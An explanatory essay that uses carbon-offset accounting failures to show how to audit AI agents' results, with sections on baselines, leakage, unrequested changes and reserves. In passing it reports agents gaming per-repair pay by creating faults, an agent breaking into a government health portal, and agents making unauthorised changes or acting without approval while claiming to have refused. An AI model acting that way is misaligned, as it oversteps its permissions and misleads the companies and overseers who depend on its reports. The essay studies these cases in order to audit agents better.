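HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and SF6 is used in electrical equipment. Both warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under Joint Implementation, a Kyoto Protocol scheme, two Russian chemical complexes earned credits for destroying waste HFC-23 and SF6. *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015), a Stockholm Environment Institute working paper, describes the case, drawing on a study by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss.

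Each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed earned 11,700 credits. In mid-2011, credits sold for over €10 each, so the credits for one tonne were worth more than €117,000. In similar projects in developing countries, destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016). Producing more of this waste gas could therefore be very profitable.

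At first, two of the three Russian projects followed rules designed to remove this incentive; the third never had such safeguards. In June 2011 the two projects dropped theirs, retroactively from January 2010, and waste production abruptly rose to levels never seen before at the plants. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per tonne of product. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 at one plant rose from 2% of useful production before crediting to 16.9%.

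Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of the credits issued for the periods without safeguards. By that estimate, the plants received 2.9 to 4.8 times as many credits as they should have for those periods. They could destroy every tonne of gas they claimed and still be over-credited, because much of the gas wouldn't have existed without the credits.

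A strict baseline can prevent this without driving participants away. Carbon Pulse describes a study by the think tank Resources for the Future of 12 HFC-23 projects in China and Mexico. Some of the factories had increased production in 2001–2004, the years that determined their baselines, and received too many credits. Others received too few because their production outgrew the baseline. The two errors nearly cancelled out, and factories took part even under strict baselines because the gas was so cheap to destroy. This may not apply where reductions cost more, according to the study. The increase in production shows that a baseline drawn from past years is safe only if the claimant didn't know which years would count.

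An agent could be in the factories' position if it writes code and also earns its supplier a fee for each fault it repairs. Suppose it repairs 150 faults in a month, but introduced 60 of them itself. The company has 90 fewer faults than it would have had without the agent, yet it pays for 150. This can happen without the supplier intending it, because training that rewards repairs and doesn't penalise new faults doesn't discourage the model from introducing them. The Russian plants show only that people respond to such an incentive, and whether agents do has yet to be tested. The company can protect itself with little effort, since the history of its code usually shows which change introduced each fault, and it can exclude repairs of the agent's own faults before paying.

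In customer service, the agent might send unclear delivery emails and then close the enquiries those emails cause. The retailer will miss this if it draws its holdout group from customers who have already written in. It should assign customers to groups before any of them get in touch, withhold the agent's emails from the holdout group, and compare how many enquiries each group sends as well as how many are closed.

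### Verra's partial reform

Under Verra's new method, VM0048, contractors map the risk and assign the baselines, which removes much of the developers' freedom to choose. The baseline starts from the average past forest loss across a whole jurisdiction, so a developer can no longer pick a reference area or extend a rising trend into the future. Verra says this keeps the total reductions credited to projects from exceeding the figure calculated for the jurisdiction.

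Swinfield and colleagues, who had traced most of the over-crediting to reference areas and forecasts, call this a substantial improvement. Pankhurst's master's thesis, *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, also found that jurisdictional baselines gave lower and more appropriate estimates of avoided deforestation than the early methods.

The firms that draw the maps have no direct stake in the number of credits. They have some interest in the number of projects, because they share the fee for assigning a baseline with Verra, according to a Verra notice reposted by Decarbonfuse. This conflict of interest is much weaker than the one developers had when they set their own baselines.

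The method's larger weakness is that it still relies on a forecast, so projects can earn credits for a general fall in clearing, as they did in Brazil, until someone updates the baseline. West and colleagues add that developers may know a forest is safe for reasons the map doesn't show.

The limit on the total doesn't prevent that kind of selection. Suppose a jurisdiction expects to lose 1,000 hectares, 500 from each of two forests, but the map wrongly assigns 800 to one and 200 to the other. If both owners join, the errors cancel. If only the first owner joins, that forest's baseline is 300 hectares too high, yet the total baseline, 800 hectares, is still under the limit. This is the Californian problem on a smaller scale. A better map can reduce it but probably not remove it.

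### Settling the comparison before the result is known

Swinfield and colleagues would go further than Verra and issue credits only after comparing the project with similar land over the same period. Developers wouldn't wait longer for their credits, because they already have to measure the forest before claiming any. Some methods for planting trees and managing forests have begun to work this way, but developers can't know in advance how many credits they will earn. Swinfield and colleagues also expect far fewer credits, so each one would have to cost more to pay for the same work.

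Calculating the baseline afterwards still leaves a choice of method. Gordon and colleagues got very different estimates from the two statistical methods they tried on Facebook's data. A seller who could pick the method after seeing the estimates would have the same advantage as a developer choosing among forecasts. The parties therefore need to agree on the method before they see any results, even if they do the calculation later.

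For an agent, the parties can do this in a short, dated document left with someone outside both companies. It should state which cases count, what outcome the parties will measure, what the agent will be compared with, when the trial starts and ends, and how to treat cases that drop out. METR similarly had developers define their tasks before the random draw in its first developer trial. The Colombian baseline suggests that a written description may not be enough, so the parties should also run the calculation on last year's data and keep the code and the answer. If they get different answers, they can settle the disagreement before either side knows whom it will favour.

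Letting the buyer set the baseline also creates a conflict of interest. A retailer that pays only for additional closures saves money by overstating how many customers the old help page would have served. A random holdout avoids the conflict because neither party chooses the comparison cases. If the parties can't run a holdout, they can hire an outside analyst to set the baseline for a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

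If conditions change during the trial, a rigid plan can give a misleading result. For example, if the retailer redesigns its website halfway through, the agreed before-and-after comparison will include the effect of the new site. The parties should be free to add a better analysis, provided they label it as a later addition and publish the original beside it.

The plan also has to cover trials that end early or disappoint. Suppose a supplier runs pilots at 20 companies, its agent has no effect at any of them, and the errors are the same as in the bell-curve example. About ten pilots will look successful, with an average gain of 8.0. Showing a new customer only those ten would be misleading, even if each trial was honest and well run. The customer should ask for a list of every pilot the supplier started and check it with the companies named.

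## Finding costs and harm outside what is measured

Even if both parties settle the comparison in advance, it covers only the outcomes they chose to measure. In *How do we deal with leakage?*, Wunder compares leakage to building a dike on a small lake. The lowest fields stay dry, but the water rises and floods land that was safe before.

### Clearing next door and clearing far away

Satellites can show extra clearing beside a project, but not whether the project caused it, which would make it activity-shifting leakage. *It's time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues) cites a study of 423 protected areas in East Africa. Forest just outside them often disappeared faster than the regional average, particularly around national parks that had slowed clearing within their borders. That looks like leakage, but people may have settled near the parks for other reasons.

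Market leakage works through prices. Suppose a project takes 100 truckloads of timber a year off the market. The price rises until extra cutting by other owners and lower demand from buyers add up to 100 truckloads. If each 1% rise leads other owners to cut 8 more truckloads and buyers to want 2 fewer, the price rises by 10%. Other owners then cut 80 extra truckloads, so 80% of the harvest has moved elsewhere. If each 1% rise instead led owners to cut 5 more and buyers to want 5 fewer, 50% would move.

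Nobody can see which trees were cut down because of that price rise. Their owners may be in another country and may react years later, and timber prices change for many other reasons. Researchers therefore have to model how buyers and sellers respond. Balmford and colleagues describe the resulting estimates as uncertain but potentially major. In one example they cite, the US government protected old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest, which cut the annual harvest there by about 2.1 billion board-feet (a measure of timber volume). In response, harvests elsewhere in North America rose by 1.7 billion board-feet, offsetting 81% of the reduction.

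Displacement can outweigh the original benefit. In a simplified calculation, Balmford and colleagues assumed that other producers would replace all the crops lost when farmland returns to nature. Restoring 1,000 square kilometres of British farmland would probably do more harm to wildlife abroad than good at home, because Britain would import the missing crops mostly from countries with more species to lose. Restoring the same area of Brazilian soy land would still produce a net gain.

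### How much projects deduct

The Berkeley Carbon Trading Project's *Quality assessment of REDD+ carbon credit projects* examined Verra's four early REDD+ methods. A briefing on the study, Carbon Market Watch's *Exposing the methodological failures of REDD+ forestry projects* (2023), reports that projects deducted an average of 4.4% for leakage. The methods prescribed rates between 10% and 70%, a range the research literature supports. Projects went below that range partly by using exceptions that allowed little or no deduction. One of the four methods left out market leakage, and all four left out leakage to other countries.

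Deducting too little for leakage multiplies the number of credits by (1 − deducted rate) ÷ (1 − true rate). If the true leakage rate is 10%, a deduction of 4.4% gives 0.956 ÷ 0.9, or 6% too many credits. If the true rate is 70%, the same deduction gives 0.956 ÷ 0.3, or 3.2 times the correct number. The leakage error could therefore be minor or nearly as large as a typical baseline error, and the two errors multiply.

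Research on timber forests is more favourable. Daigneault, Sohngen and colleagues (2025), in *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*, modelled the world timber market and found that the amount of harvesting that moves elsewhere is a poor guide to how much carbon is lost. Higher timber prices lead some owners to cut more, but also encourage owners to invest in their forests, which then store more carbon. If the extra carbon exceeds the losses, leakage is negative and the project's benefit is greater than measured.

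The estimates below are for extended-rotation projects, in which the owner waits longer between harvests, and set-aside projects, in which the owner stops harvesting permanently.

| Project | Worldwide, at current coverage | Worldwide, if many more forests join | United States, over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended rotation | 15% to 35% | 35% to 40% | 29.6% |
| Set-aside | −15% to −10% | −5% to 0% | −0.8% |

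The worldwide ranges come from slides that Daigneault (2024) presented before the study was final. The American figures are averages that Krapfl, in *New research on forest carbon leakage supports ACR's approach*, calculated from the published results.

These findings don't show that 4.4% was enough for REDD+ projects. The model covers forests managed for timber, where higher timber prices can give owners a reason to grow trees. Many REDD+ projects try to stop people clearing forest for farmland, which higher beef or soy prices encourage. The exceptions are also a problem whatever the true rate is, because a project that uses one to avoid a deduction hasn't measured anything.

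People on both sides of this argument have interests in it. Carbon Market Watch, which wants companies to stop using forest credits as offsets, paid for the Berkeley study. The Nature Conservancy (TNC), which has its own carbon markets team, led the timber study. According to TNC's *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought*, the researchers are also using the results in a new leakage tool for Verra's standard. Krapfl, director of forestry at the carbon registry ACR, cites the study to defend ACR's flat 30% deduction for timber projects. The defence is reasonable on these figures, because 30% is slightly above the higher American estimate. But that estimate averages six forest types, so 30% may well be too low for some of them.

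### Where an agent's costs can go

The retailer's agent saves 100 hours of staff time a month compared with the old help page, but some of that work may reappear elsewhere. Suppose the retailer's call centre, which has a separate budget, counts calls from both groups in the holdout. Over the next two weeks, 5% of the customers with access to the agent call, compared with 2% of the others. Across 10,000 customers, that is 300 extra calls, or 40 hours of work at eight minutes each. Supervisors also spend 20 hours reading the agent's conversations. The net saving is therefore 40 hours and the leakage rate is 60%, even though the support team's own figures are correct.

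The holdout reveals the extra calls because each call belongs to a customer in one group or the other. It doesn't reveal the supervisors' time, which has to come from timesheets. It may also miss changes the agent makes unasked, such as "correcting" an address the warehouse relies on. If a parcel goes missing as a result, the warehouse staff who sort it out may never learn why.

Indirect displacement is closer to market leakage, because other people or systems respond to what the agent does. The 300 extra calls make everyone wait longer on the phone, including the held-out customers, so comparing the two groups won't show the longer wait. If word spreads that the agent grants refunds easily, more customers may ask for them. To detect such effects, the auditor has to compare larger units, such as national shops that have the agent and national shops that don't have it yet, each with its own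 call centre.

There seems to be very little evidence on how large these indirect effects are for agents, partly because a test environment usually contains nobody who could respond to what the agent does. In the timber model, leakage grew as more forests joined. It seems likely to grow with scale for agents too, since a call centre can absorb 15 extra calls from a pilot with 500 customers more easily than 300 from a full launch. Low leakage in a pilot is therefore weak evidence of low leakage after a full launch.

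Some costs fall on people who have nothing to do with the company or its customers. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes acting prime minister Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor", since the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics. But OpenAI didn't notify the government until September, and the investigation, taskforce and review that followed took up staff time, which a score for the research task would leave out.

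### Testing for changes nobody requested

Many graders miss unrequested changes because they check only for the requested one. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes this gap in its own tests, where an agent that creates the right record and also a second, unwanted one still passes. AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and people that Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, also checks for unexpected changes. A similar test of the retailer's agent would check that the refund exists and that no other order, address or setting has changed.

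*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is mainly about changes that agents make without being asked. The researchers wrote 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and listed the changes the user had authorised for each one. A program then removed the authorised changes, and a few bookkeeping ones, from the agent's changes and counted the rest as unauthorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series hasn't authorised it to cancel the whole series.

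Eleven models attempted each task once and made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. Among runs that reached the goal, the share was 12.8%, but that is too high as a measure of how often an agent does the job and also makes an unauthorised change. It includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question before changing anything. Those tasks had no required end state, so every run counted as reaching the goal. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change.

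A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Newer models may do better. In a smaller experiment, a confirmation policy reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but it also lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. A company that looked only at success would probably have rejected the policy.

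The list of authorised changes is partly a matter of judgement. An assistant answering a customer's email about an outage might sensibly add a note to the internal ticket, but the benchmark counts the note as a violation. Three independent reviewers checked a sample of the program's verdicts. A clear majority of them formed a view in 78 cases, and it matched the program's verdict in 72. When the researchers counted only changes visible outside the company, the overall rate fell from 15.2% to 7.6%.

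A record of an agent's requests may not show all their effects. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) compared the whole database before and after each run. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before changing a company's systems. Models from all six families studied went ahead without approval at least once, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32 runs. Models from one family made the change while saying they had refused, so anyone reading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

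No model caused damage in every run of any task. If a model does damage in 16% of runs, an auditor who runs the task once has an 84% chance of seeing no damage. The auditor would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The comparison program also needs testing. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested its program by deliberately damaging each type of database and confirming that the program detected the damage. The program also checked for new access privileges and altered settings, which may not cause harm until later.

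### Choosing what to compare the world with

Comparing a database before and after works well in a test, where usually only the agent changes anything. In a working company, other people make changes too, and some things would have got worse without the agent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied what an agent's side effects should be measured against. The agents they trained tried to maximise

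task reward − *β* × distance from the baseline state

where *β* sets how much side effects count. They tried three baseline states:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was before the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

An invented example shows how they differ. A database holds 100 orders in the morning. By eleven, customers have cancelled 5 of them. A faulty clean-up program will delete another 40 at noon unless the agent stops it. The agent stops it at eleven and immediately earns its reward. It can then leave the database alone, restore the 5 cancelled orders, or delete the 40 rescued orders itself. The table shows the penalty for each choice, with one point for every order that exists in only one of the two states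 compared.

| What the agent does next | Orders left | Starting state (100 orders) | Inaction (55 orders) | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the database alone | 95 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Restores the cancelled orders | 100 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Deletes the rescued orders | 55 | 45 | 0 | 80 |

The agent should leave the database alone, but only the stepwise inaction baseline gives that choice the lowest penalty. Under the starting-state baseline, the customers' cancellations count as damage, so the agent does best by reversing them. Under the inaction baseline, it does best by deleting the 40 orders it saved. Those orders would have disappeared without the agent, so their survival counts as a side effect, and deleting them removes the penalty without losing the reward the agent already has.

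Under stepwise inaction, the agent loses 40 points for the rescue once, when it earns the reward. This penalty accounts for the deletions that would have followed at noon. Any later deletion is a new action with its own 40-point penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues observed both problems in small simulated worlds. With the starting-state baseline and two of their three distance measures, the agent took a plate of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner could eat it. With the inaction baseline and most versions of the measures, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. The agent did neither with the stepwise inaction baseline.

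These worlds were very simple, and the researchers could simulate perfectly what would happen if the agent did nothing. Doing nothing is also sometimes a poor baseline for measuring harm. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Agents built on language models can also undo good work when they are falsely accused of making mistakes. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents accused in this way damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs. Stronger models often did this even after finding evidence that the work was right. An auditor would be wise to save a copy of the end state before questioning an agent about it.

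### Measuring what you can and deducting for the rest

The buyer and supplier should agree on what the agent may change and which costs count against its result before it starts, while neither side knows which costs will turn out to be large. For the retailer, these should include costs to the call centre, the warehouse and the supervisors, even though they are outside the support team.

The next step is to list everyone the agent could harm or create extra work for. Balmford and colleagues recommend that conservation projects track how much food or timber they stop producing, because someone else will probably supply it. The equivalent for an agent is to track the needs it leaves unmet. A customer whose problem remains may phone, visit a shop or ask their bank to reverse the payment, all of which create work for other people. The list should also include everyone who checks the agent's work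 or uses the records it can alter.

The auditor then measures the harm where it occurs, using call records, timesheets and a comparison of the affected databases. Finding no harm isn't always a good sign, because an agent that makes no difference to any other team may not be doing much. Balmford and colleagues suggest looking more closely at carbon projects that report almost no lost production, because some have prevented leakage while others have protected land that nobody was going to use.

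Preventing displacement may be easier than measuring it. The Gola Rainforest Project in Sierra Leone helps local farmers grow more cocoa and staple crops, so they have less need to clear forest elsewhere. Similarly, the retailer could offer customers a quick way to reach a person from the chat, which would keep unresolved problems in a queue the support team already counts.

The parties should agree on a default deduction for costs that nobody can measure, as ACR has done for timber. Carbon Market Watch argues that difficulty in measuring international leakage is no excuse for assuming it is zero, and the same applies to the unmeasured costs of using agents. But no research seems to support a particular percentage for agents, so the parties should label their figure as an assumption. If the retailer deducts 25% from the 40 hours that remain after the extra calls and reviews, it is left with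 30 hours.

The default leakage rate shouldn't be an average if suppliers can choose to measure instead. Suppose true leakage is spread evenly between 0% and 40% across suppliers, and the default is 20%. Suppliers who know their rate is below 20% will measure it. The others will accept the default, even though their leakage averages 30%. A default near the top of the plausible range removes the advantage of accepting it and gives suppliers a reason to collect the data.

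A percentage deduction doesn't work for rare, severe harm, because no fixed share of a month's closed enquiries corresponds to a break-in at a government agency or the loss of a customer database. For such harm, the company should restrict which systems the agent can reach and agree in advance who will report an incident and how quickly, and who will pay for the damage.

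## Checking that results last, and holding back credit until they do

An auditor who has confirmed a result, estimated what it added and deducted its costs knows what it was worth on the day of the check, but a fire or a software update can still undo it later. *Buffer Pools & Beyond* (Gupton, Kuebbing and colleagues, 2026) defines the durability of a carbon credit by how long the carbon stays out of the atmosphere and how likely it is to stay there that long. An agent's supplier should state both for the agent's results. A promise that repairs will last six months means little unless the supplier also says what share of them will last that long.

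### How a buffer pool works

California's forest offset programme promises to keep each credited tonne out of the atmosphere for at least 100 years. No landowner can guarantee that for a single forest, so the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), runs a buffer pool. Each project contributes a share of its credits based on its risks. The table shows the contribution rates under the programme's 2015 rules and the make-up of the pool in January 2022, using figures from CarbonPlan's study *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (2022).

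| Risk | Share of credits a project contributes | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2% to 4% | 19% |
| Disease and insects | 3% | 18% |
| Wind, ice, floods and other natural disasters | 3% | 18% |
| Bankruptcy, excess logging and other financial or management risks | 1% to 9% | 44% |

After a fire, the owner surveys the forest and reports the loss. CARB then cancels one credit from the pool for every tonne lost, up to the number the project earned. Any credit in the pool can cover any loss outside the owner's control, whatever risk it was set aside for. As long as the pool doesn't run out, the credits companies have already bought stay valid.

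If fire destroys a fraction *r* of the credited carbon each year, the fraction lost after 100 years is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰. A contribution of 4% therefore covers 100 years of fire losses only if *r* is at most about 0.04%, or 4 hectares in every 10,000 each year. At 0.5% a year, fire would destroy 39% of the credited carbon over the century.

CarbonPlan found no published analysis behind California's rates, which may have been educated guesses. The rate for financial risk also looks low. According to one estimate cited in the study, even companies with the best credit rating have about a 20% chance of defaulting within 100 years. A bankrupt owner's trees may well stay standing, though.

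### California's record

By January 2022, fire had seriously damaged six projects. CARB had verified the losses from two of the fires, which took 1.1 million credits from the pool. For the other four projects, CarbonPlan estimated a further loss of 4.6 to 5.7 million credits, using satellite maps of dead trees or the death rates from similar earlier fires. Projects had contributed about 6.0 million credits to cover all fire losses for 100 years, so the verified and estimated losses together equalled 95% to 114% of that reserve in less than a decade. Most of the damage came from the record fire seasons of 2020 and 2021. The programme may have been unlucky to have them so early, but the researchers expect fires to get worse as the climate warms.

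Credits set aside for other risks can make up the shortfall only if those risks turn out smaller than expected. Sudden oak death, a tree disease, makes that doubtful. Twenty projects contain tanoak, the species it kills most readily. In CarbonPlan's middle scenario, the disease kills half the tanoak in the 17 of these projects that also contain bay laurel, which helps it spread. Covering that loss would take 6.3 million credits, 110% of the reserve for all diseases and insects. A milder scenario would take 82% of the reserve and a harsher one 159%. These are projections, and CARB had not yet verified any losses from disease.

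The pool is also small relative to the carbon that could be lost, because projects contribute a share of their credits but can lose any of the carbon in their trees. In 74 projects that CarbonPlan examined, contributions were 16.8% of the credits but only 4.5% of the carbon in the forest. Suppose a forest holds 400,000 tonnes of carbon, has earned 100,000 credits and has put 17,000 of them into the pool. If a fire destroys a tenth of the carbon, it releases 40,000 tonnes, and CARB has to cancel 40,000 credits, more than twice what the project contributed.

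*California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley, 2025) estimated that fire had used almost 40% of the whole pool. In July 2026, a fire burned more than half of the Opal Mountain project in Oregon. *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects* (Badgley, 2026) projected that the fire would take over 500,000 credits from the pool, about 2% of what remained.

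*Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* (Wu, Badgley and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how large the pool needs to be. The researchers combined forest surveys, satellite data and models of fire, drought and insects to map the risk of carbon loss across the contiguous United States over 100 years. According to a summary by Tsinghua University, where the lead author works, 116 Californian offset projects would need a pool of about 82.4 million tonnes, 6.2 times what they have. When the researchers varied their assumptions about climate, damage severity and other factors, the pool needed to be 2.2 to 8.0 times its current size, with an average of 6.3.

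The range is wide, and the study isn't fully independent of CarbonPlan's earlier one because they share authors. But even at the favourable end, the pool holds less than half of what it needs. Much of the difference comes from climate change. UC Santa Barbara's *Carbon markets underestimate the risks U.S. forests face from climate change* reports that accounting for climate change raises the share of the country projected to lose forest carbon to fire from 10% to 33%.

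New projects in wetter places, such as coastal Alaska, keep adding credits to the pool, as its defenders point out, but the pool has to insure those projects' carbon too. They help only if they lose less than they contribute. The problem extends beyond California. REDD-Monitor's *New research finds that Verra's buffer pool for REDD projects is way too small* describes a study by Anderegg, Trugman and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about Verra.

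Better rates are possible. The Paris Agreement's new crediting system has published a draft tool that sets them by location, using an extension of the maps by Wu's group. Danny Cullenward describes the tool in the Kleinman Center's *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks*. He helped make those maps and sits on the panel that drafted the tool. For agents, the equivalent is a reserve based on recorded failures, and a company can collect those records much faster than a forester can collect records of forest losses.

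### A loss that nobody had published

In September 2020, the Lionshead Fire burned through the Warm Springs project in Oregon. The rules give an owner 23 months to submit a verified estimate of the remaining carbon. Badgley found that after 60 months neither the owner nor CARB had published one. CARB and the registry ACR had earlier told CarbonPlan that the project had reported properly, but that the information was not public for technical reasons.

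Meanwhile, CARB reported that the pool held 28.3 million credits. Badgley calculates that including the Lionshead loss would shrink it by about 10%, to roughly 25.5 million. The published balance was therefore too high even if everyone had followed the rules. When losses are reported slowly, a reserve's published balance is most misleading just after a disaster, when people most need to know what is left.

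CARB could have avoided this by deducting a provisional estimate immediately and correcting it after the survey. This was feasible, since CarbonPlan had a usable range of satellite estimates for the four unverified fires by 2022.

### Crediting only the time that carbon stays stored

Balmford, Keshav and colleagues (2023), in *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits*, criticise buffer pools for a different reason. The pool covers later losses, so whoever is looking after the forest at that point has no incentive to prevent them. The researchers propose assuming from the start that a project will eventually release its carbon, and crediting only the value of delaying that release.

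They measure that value with the social cost of carbon, which is the total damage caused by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money. A later release does less damage in today's money because the extra warming starts later. The share of a permanent credit's value that a temporary one keeps is called its equivalent permanence:

equivalent permanence = 1 − (present cost of expected releases ÷ value of permanent storage)

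Suppose, with invented figures, that the social cost of carbon rises by 2% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and a forest releases the whole tonne after 30 years. The release cancels (1.02 ÷ 1.03)³⁰ = 0.75 of the value of permanent storage. The temporary credit is worth the remaining 0.25, so a buyer would need four to match one permanent tonne. Balmford and colleagues calculated values between 0.26 and 0.39 for three typical projects, or about two and a half to four credits per permanent tonne.

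The forecast of releases is deliberately pessimistic, and later monitoring corrects it. Suppose a project saves 100 tonnes of carbon in its first decade, and the forecast assumes that 50 of them will be released in the second. If none are, and the project saves another 60, it earns credit for 110 tonnes in the second decade, because its first credit was reduced to allow for a loss of 50 that didn't happen. If the forest loses more than forecast, the project earns less credit next time, so its managers have a reason to protect carbon they have already sold.

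The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At rates below about 2% a year, future damage counts for more, so temporary credits become much more expensive. Some researchers argue that storage has little value if it ends before the date of a temperature target. Balmford and colleagues reply that delaying damage is worth something in itself, just as an extra year of life is worth having even if it doesn't help to meet a life-expectancy target for people not yet born. That is a good reason to pay for temporary storage, but it doesn't make such storage physically equivalent to fossil emissions, whose effects last for centuries.

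The same idea is simpler to apply to an agent's work because nobody has to price the damage. A repair that prevents 10 support calls a month and lasts four months prevents 40 calls, and a contract can pay for each month the repair works. Monthly payment doesn't suit a result whose value comes all at once, such as a correct refund.

Balmford and colleagues also treat permanence as additionality measured over time. By that measure, an agent's effect can shrink even if its results last. Suppose an agent works on 100 software faults, and the company leaves another 100, chosen at random, to its usual staff. After a week, 75 of the agent's faults have a working repair, compared with 20 of the staff's. After six months, the figures are 70 and 60, because the staff have caught up. Only five of the agent's repairs have been lost, but its additional effect has fallen from 55 to 10. The auditor has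 to re-check both groups of faults to detect this.

### How long agents' work lasts

The best evidence comes from open-source software, where anyone can see when a later change replaces a line of code. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed nearly 650,000 lines that agents and people had added to 215 projects. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code in 182 projects for about a year and classified the reason for each later change. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later changes that fixed a fault introduced by an earlier one, and used human reviewers and a model to confirm the link.

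| Study | What the researchers counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines changed or deleted by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Accepted changes that needed a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |

On this evidence, projects don't replace agents' code sooner than people's, but they may have to correct it more often. Xia and Miller estimated that agents' code had a 49% higher rate of corrective changes than people's code in the same projects (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' code (interval 1.10 to 2.39). The lower end of each interval is close to no difference.

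The results also depend on how researchers measure. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman's group later analysed its data in 88 ways and re-ran the designs of five other studies. On its data, Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes depended on the method used to sort changes into fixes and other work. It seems fair to expect somewhat more repairs to agents' code, but a buyer shouldn't base a contract on a figure of 49%. Much of the code dates from 2025, and current agents may do better.

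A line of code that nobody changes may still be wrong, perhaps because nobody has found the fault yet or nobody uses the line. An auditor should therefore test old results instead of assuming they're correct, just as the auditor shouldn't assume that the retailer's agent succeeded with customers who didn't reply.

Reviewing changes before accepting them may help. Xia and Miller found that for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project accepted without review, its agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to people's code. This is only an association, and the project characteristics they studied explained only 6% of the variation in total. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that in 70% of the confirmed fixes to agents' code, the agent that wrote the code also fixed it, so a contract that pays per repair needs to exclude repairs of the agent's own faults.

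There is less evidence about customer service. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, staff took over chats that were too difficult for the agent. Customers came back about as often after these chats as after chats that staff had handled from the start. That is reassuring about the handover, but it doesn't show how long the agent's own resolutions last.

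The waiting period also has to be longer than the time staff normally take to notice a problem. Zendesk waits 72 hours before it counts a resolution, and promises not to charge if a customer comes back within that time. In a comment on Zendesk's announcement, one Zendesk client described enquiries that staff didn't reach until after the weekend, when the 72 hours had passed and the system had already counted them as resolved. The client estimated that about 30% of roughly 100 enquiries were wrongly counted. This is only one complaint, and Zendesk may have changed its rules since.

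### How large a reserve should be

In an invented example, a supplier sells 1,000 software repairs, and each has a 5% chance of failing within six months, independently of the others. On average 50 repairs fail, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9. A reserve set two standard deviations above the average, at 50 + 2 × 6.9 or about 64 repairs, would cover the failures roughly 97 times in 100.

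Now suppose 300 of the repairs rely on the same outside payment service. If that service changes its interface, all 300 stop working at once. About 5% of the other 700, or 35, fail for ordinary reasons, so the company loses about 335 repairs, more than five times the reserve.

This danger is easy to miss in an average. If the chance of such a change is 10%, the expected number of failures rises only from 50 to 78.5. The standard deviation rises to about 86, so the same rule now gives a reserve of 250, which still isn't enough if the service changes. The rule works when losses come from many small, separate failures, but when one event causes most of the loss, the reserve has to be based on the size of that event.

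A bigger portfolio doesn't help either, as long as the same share of it relies on the service.

| Repairs sold | Reserve for independent failures | Expected loss if the shared service changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4% | 33.5% |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 33.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 33.5% |

One disease can threaten 20 forest projects at once, though the projects have different owners and soils. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, and often the same instructions and tools. If the model tends to get a program's date handling wrong, every copy is likely to make the same mistake wherever dates matter. An update can also change every copy's behavior on the same day.

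This argument rests on how the systems work, and there seems to be little direct evidence on how often copies fail together. The closest evidence is in Rahman's later paper, where a single change often modified many lines in a project. When the researchers treated each line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that projects modified code from one agent, Devin, sooner than people's code. When they allowed for lines from the same project changing together, only 3 did. An auditor who counts 1,000 repairs as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence can be overconfident in the same way.

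Reducing the shared risk is often cheaper than insuring against it. If the 300 repairs relied on three unrelated services, 100 on each, and one service failed, the company would lose about 145 repairs instead of 335. The company can also keep the old version of the code, so it has a working program to restore while someone redoes the repairs.

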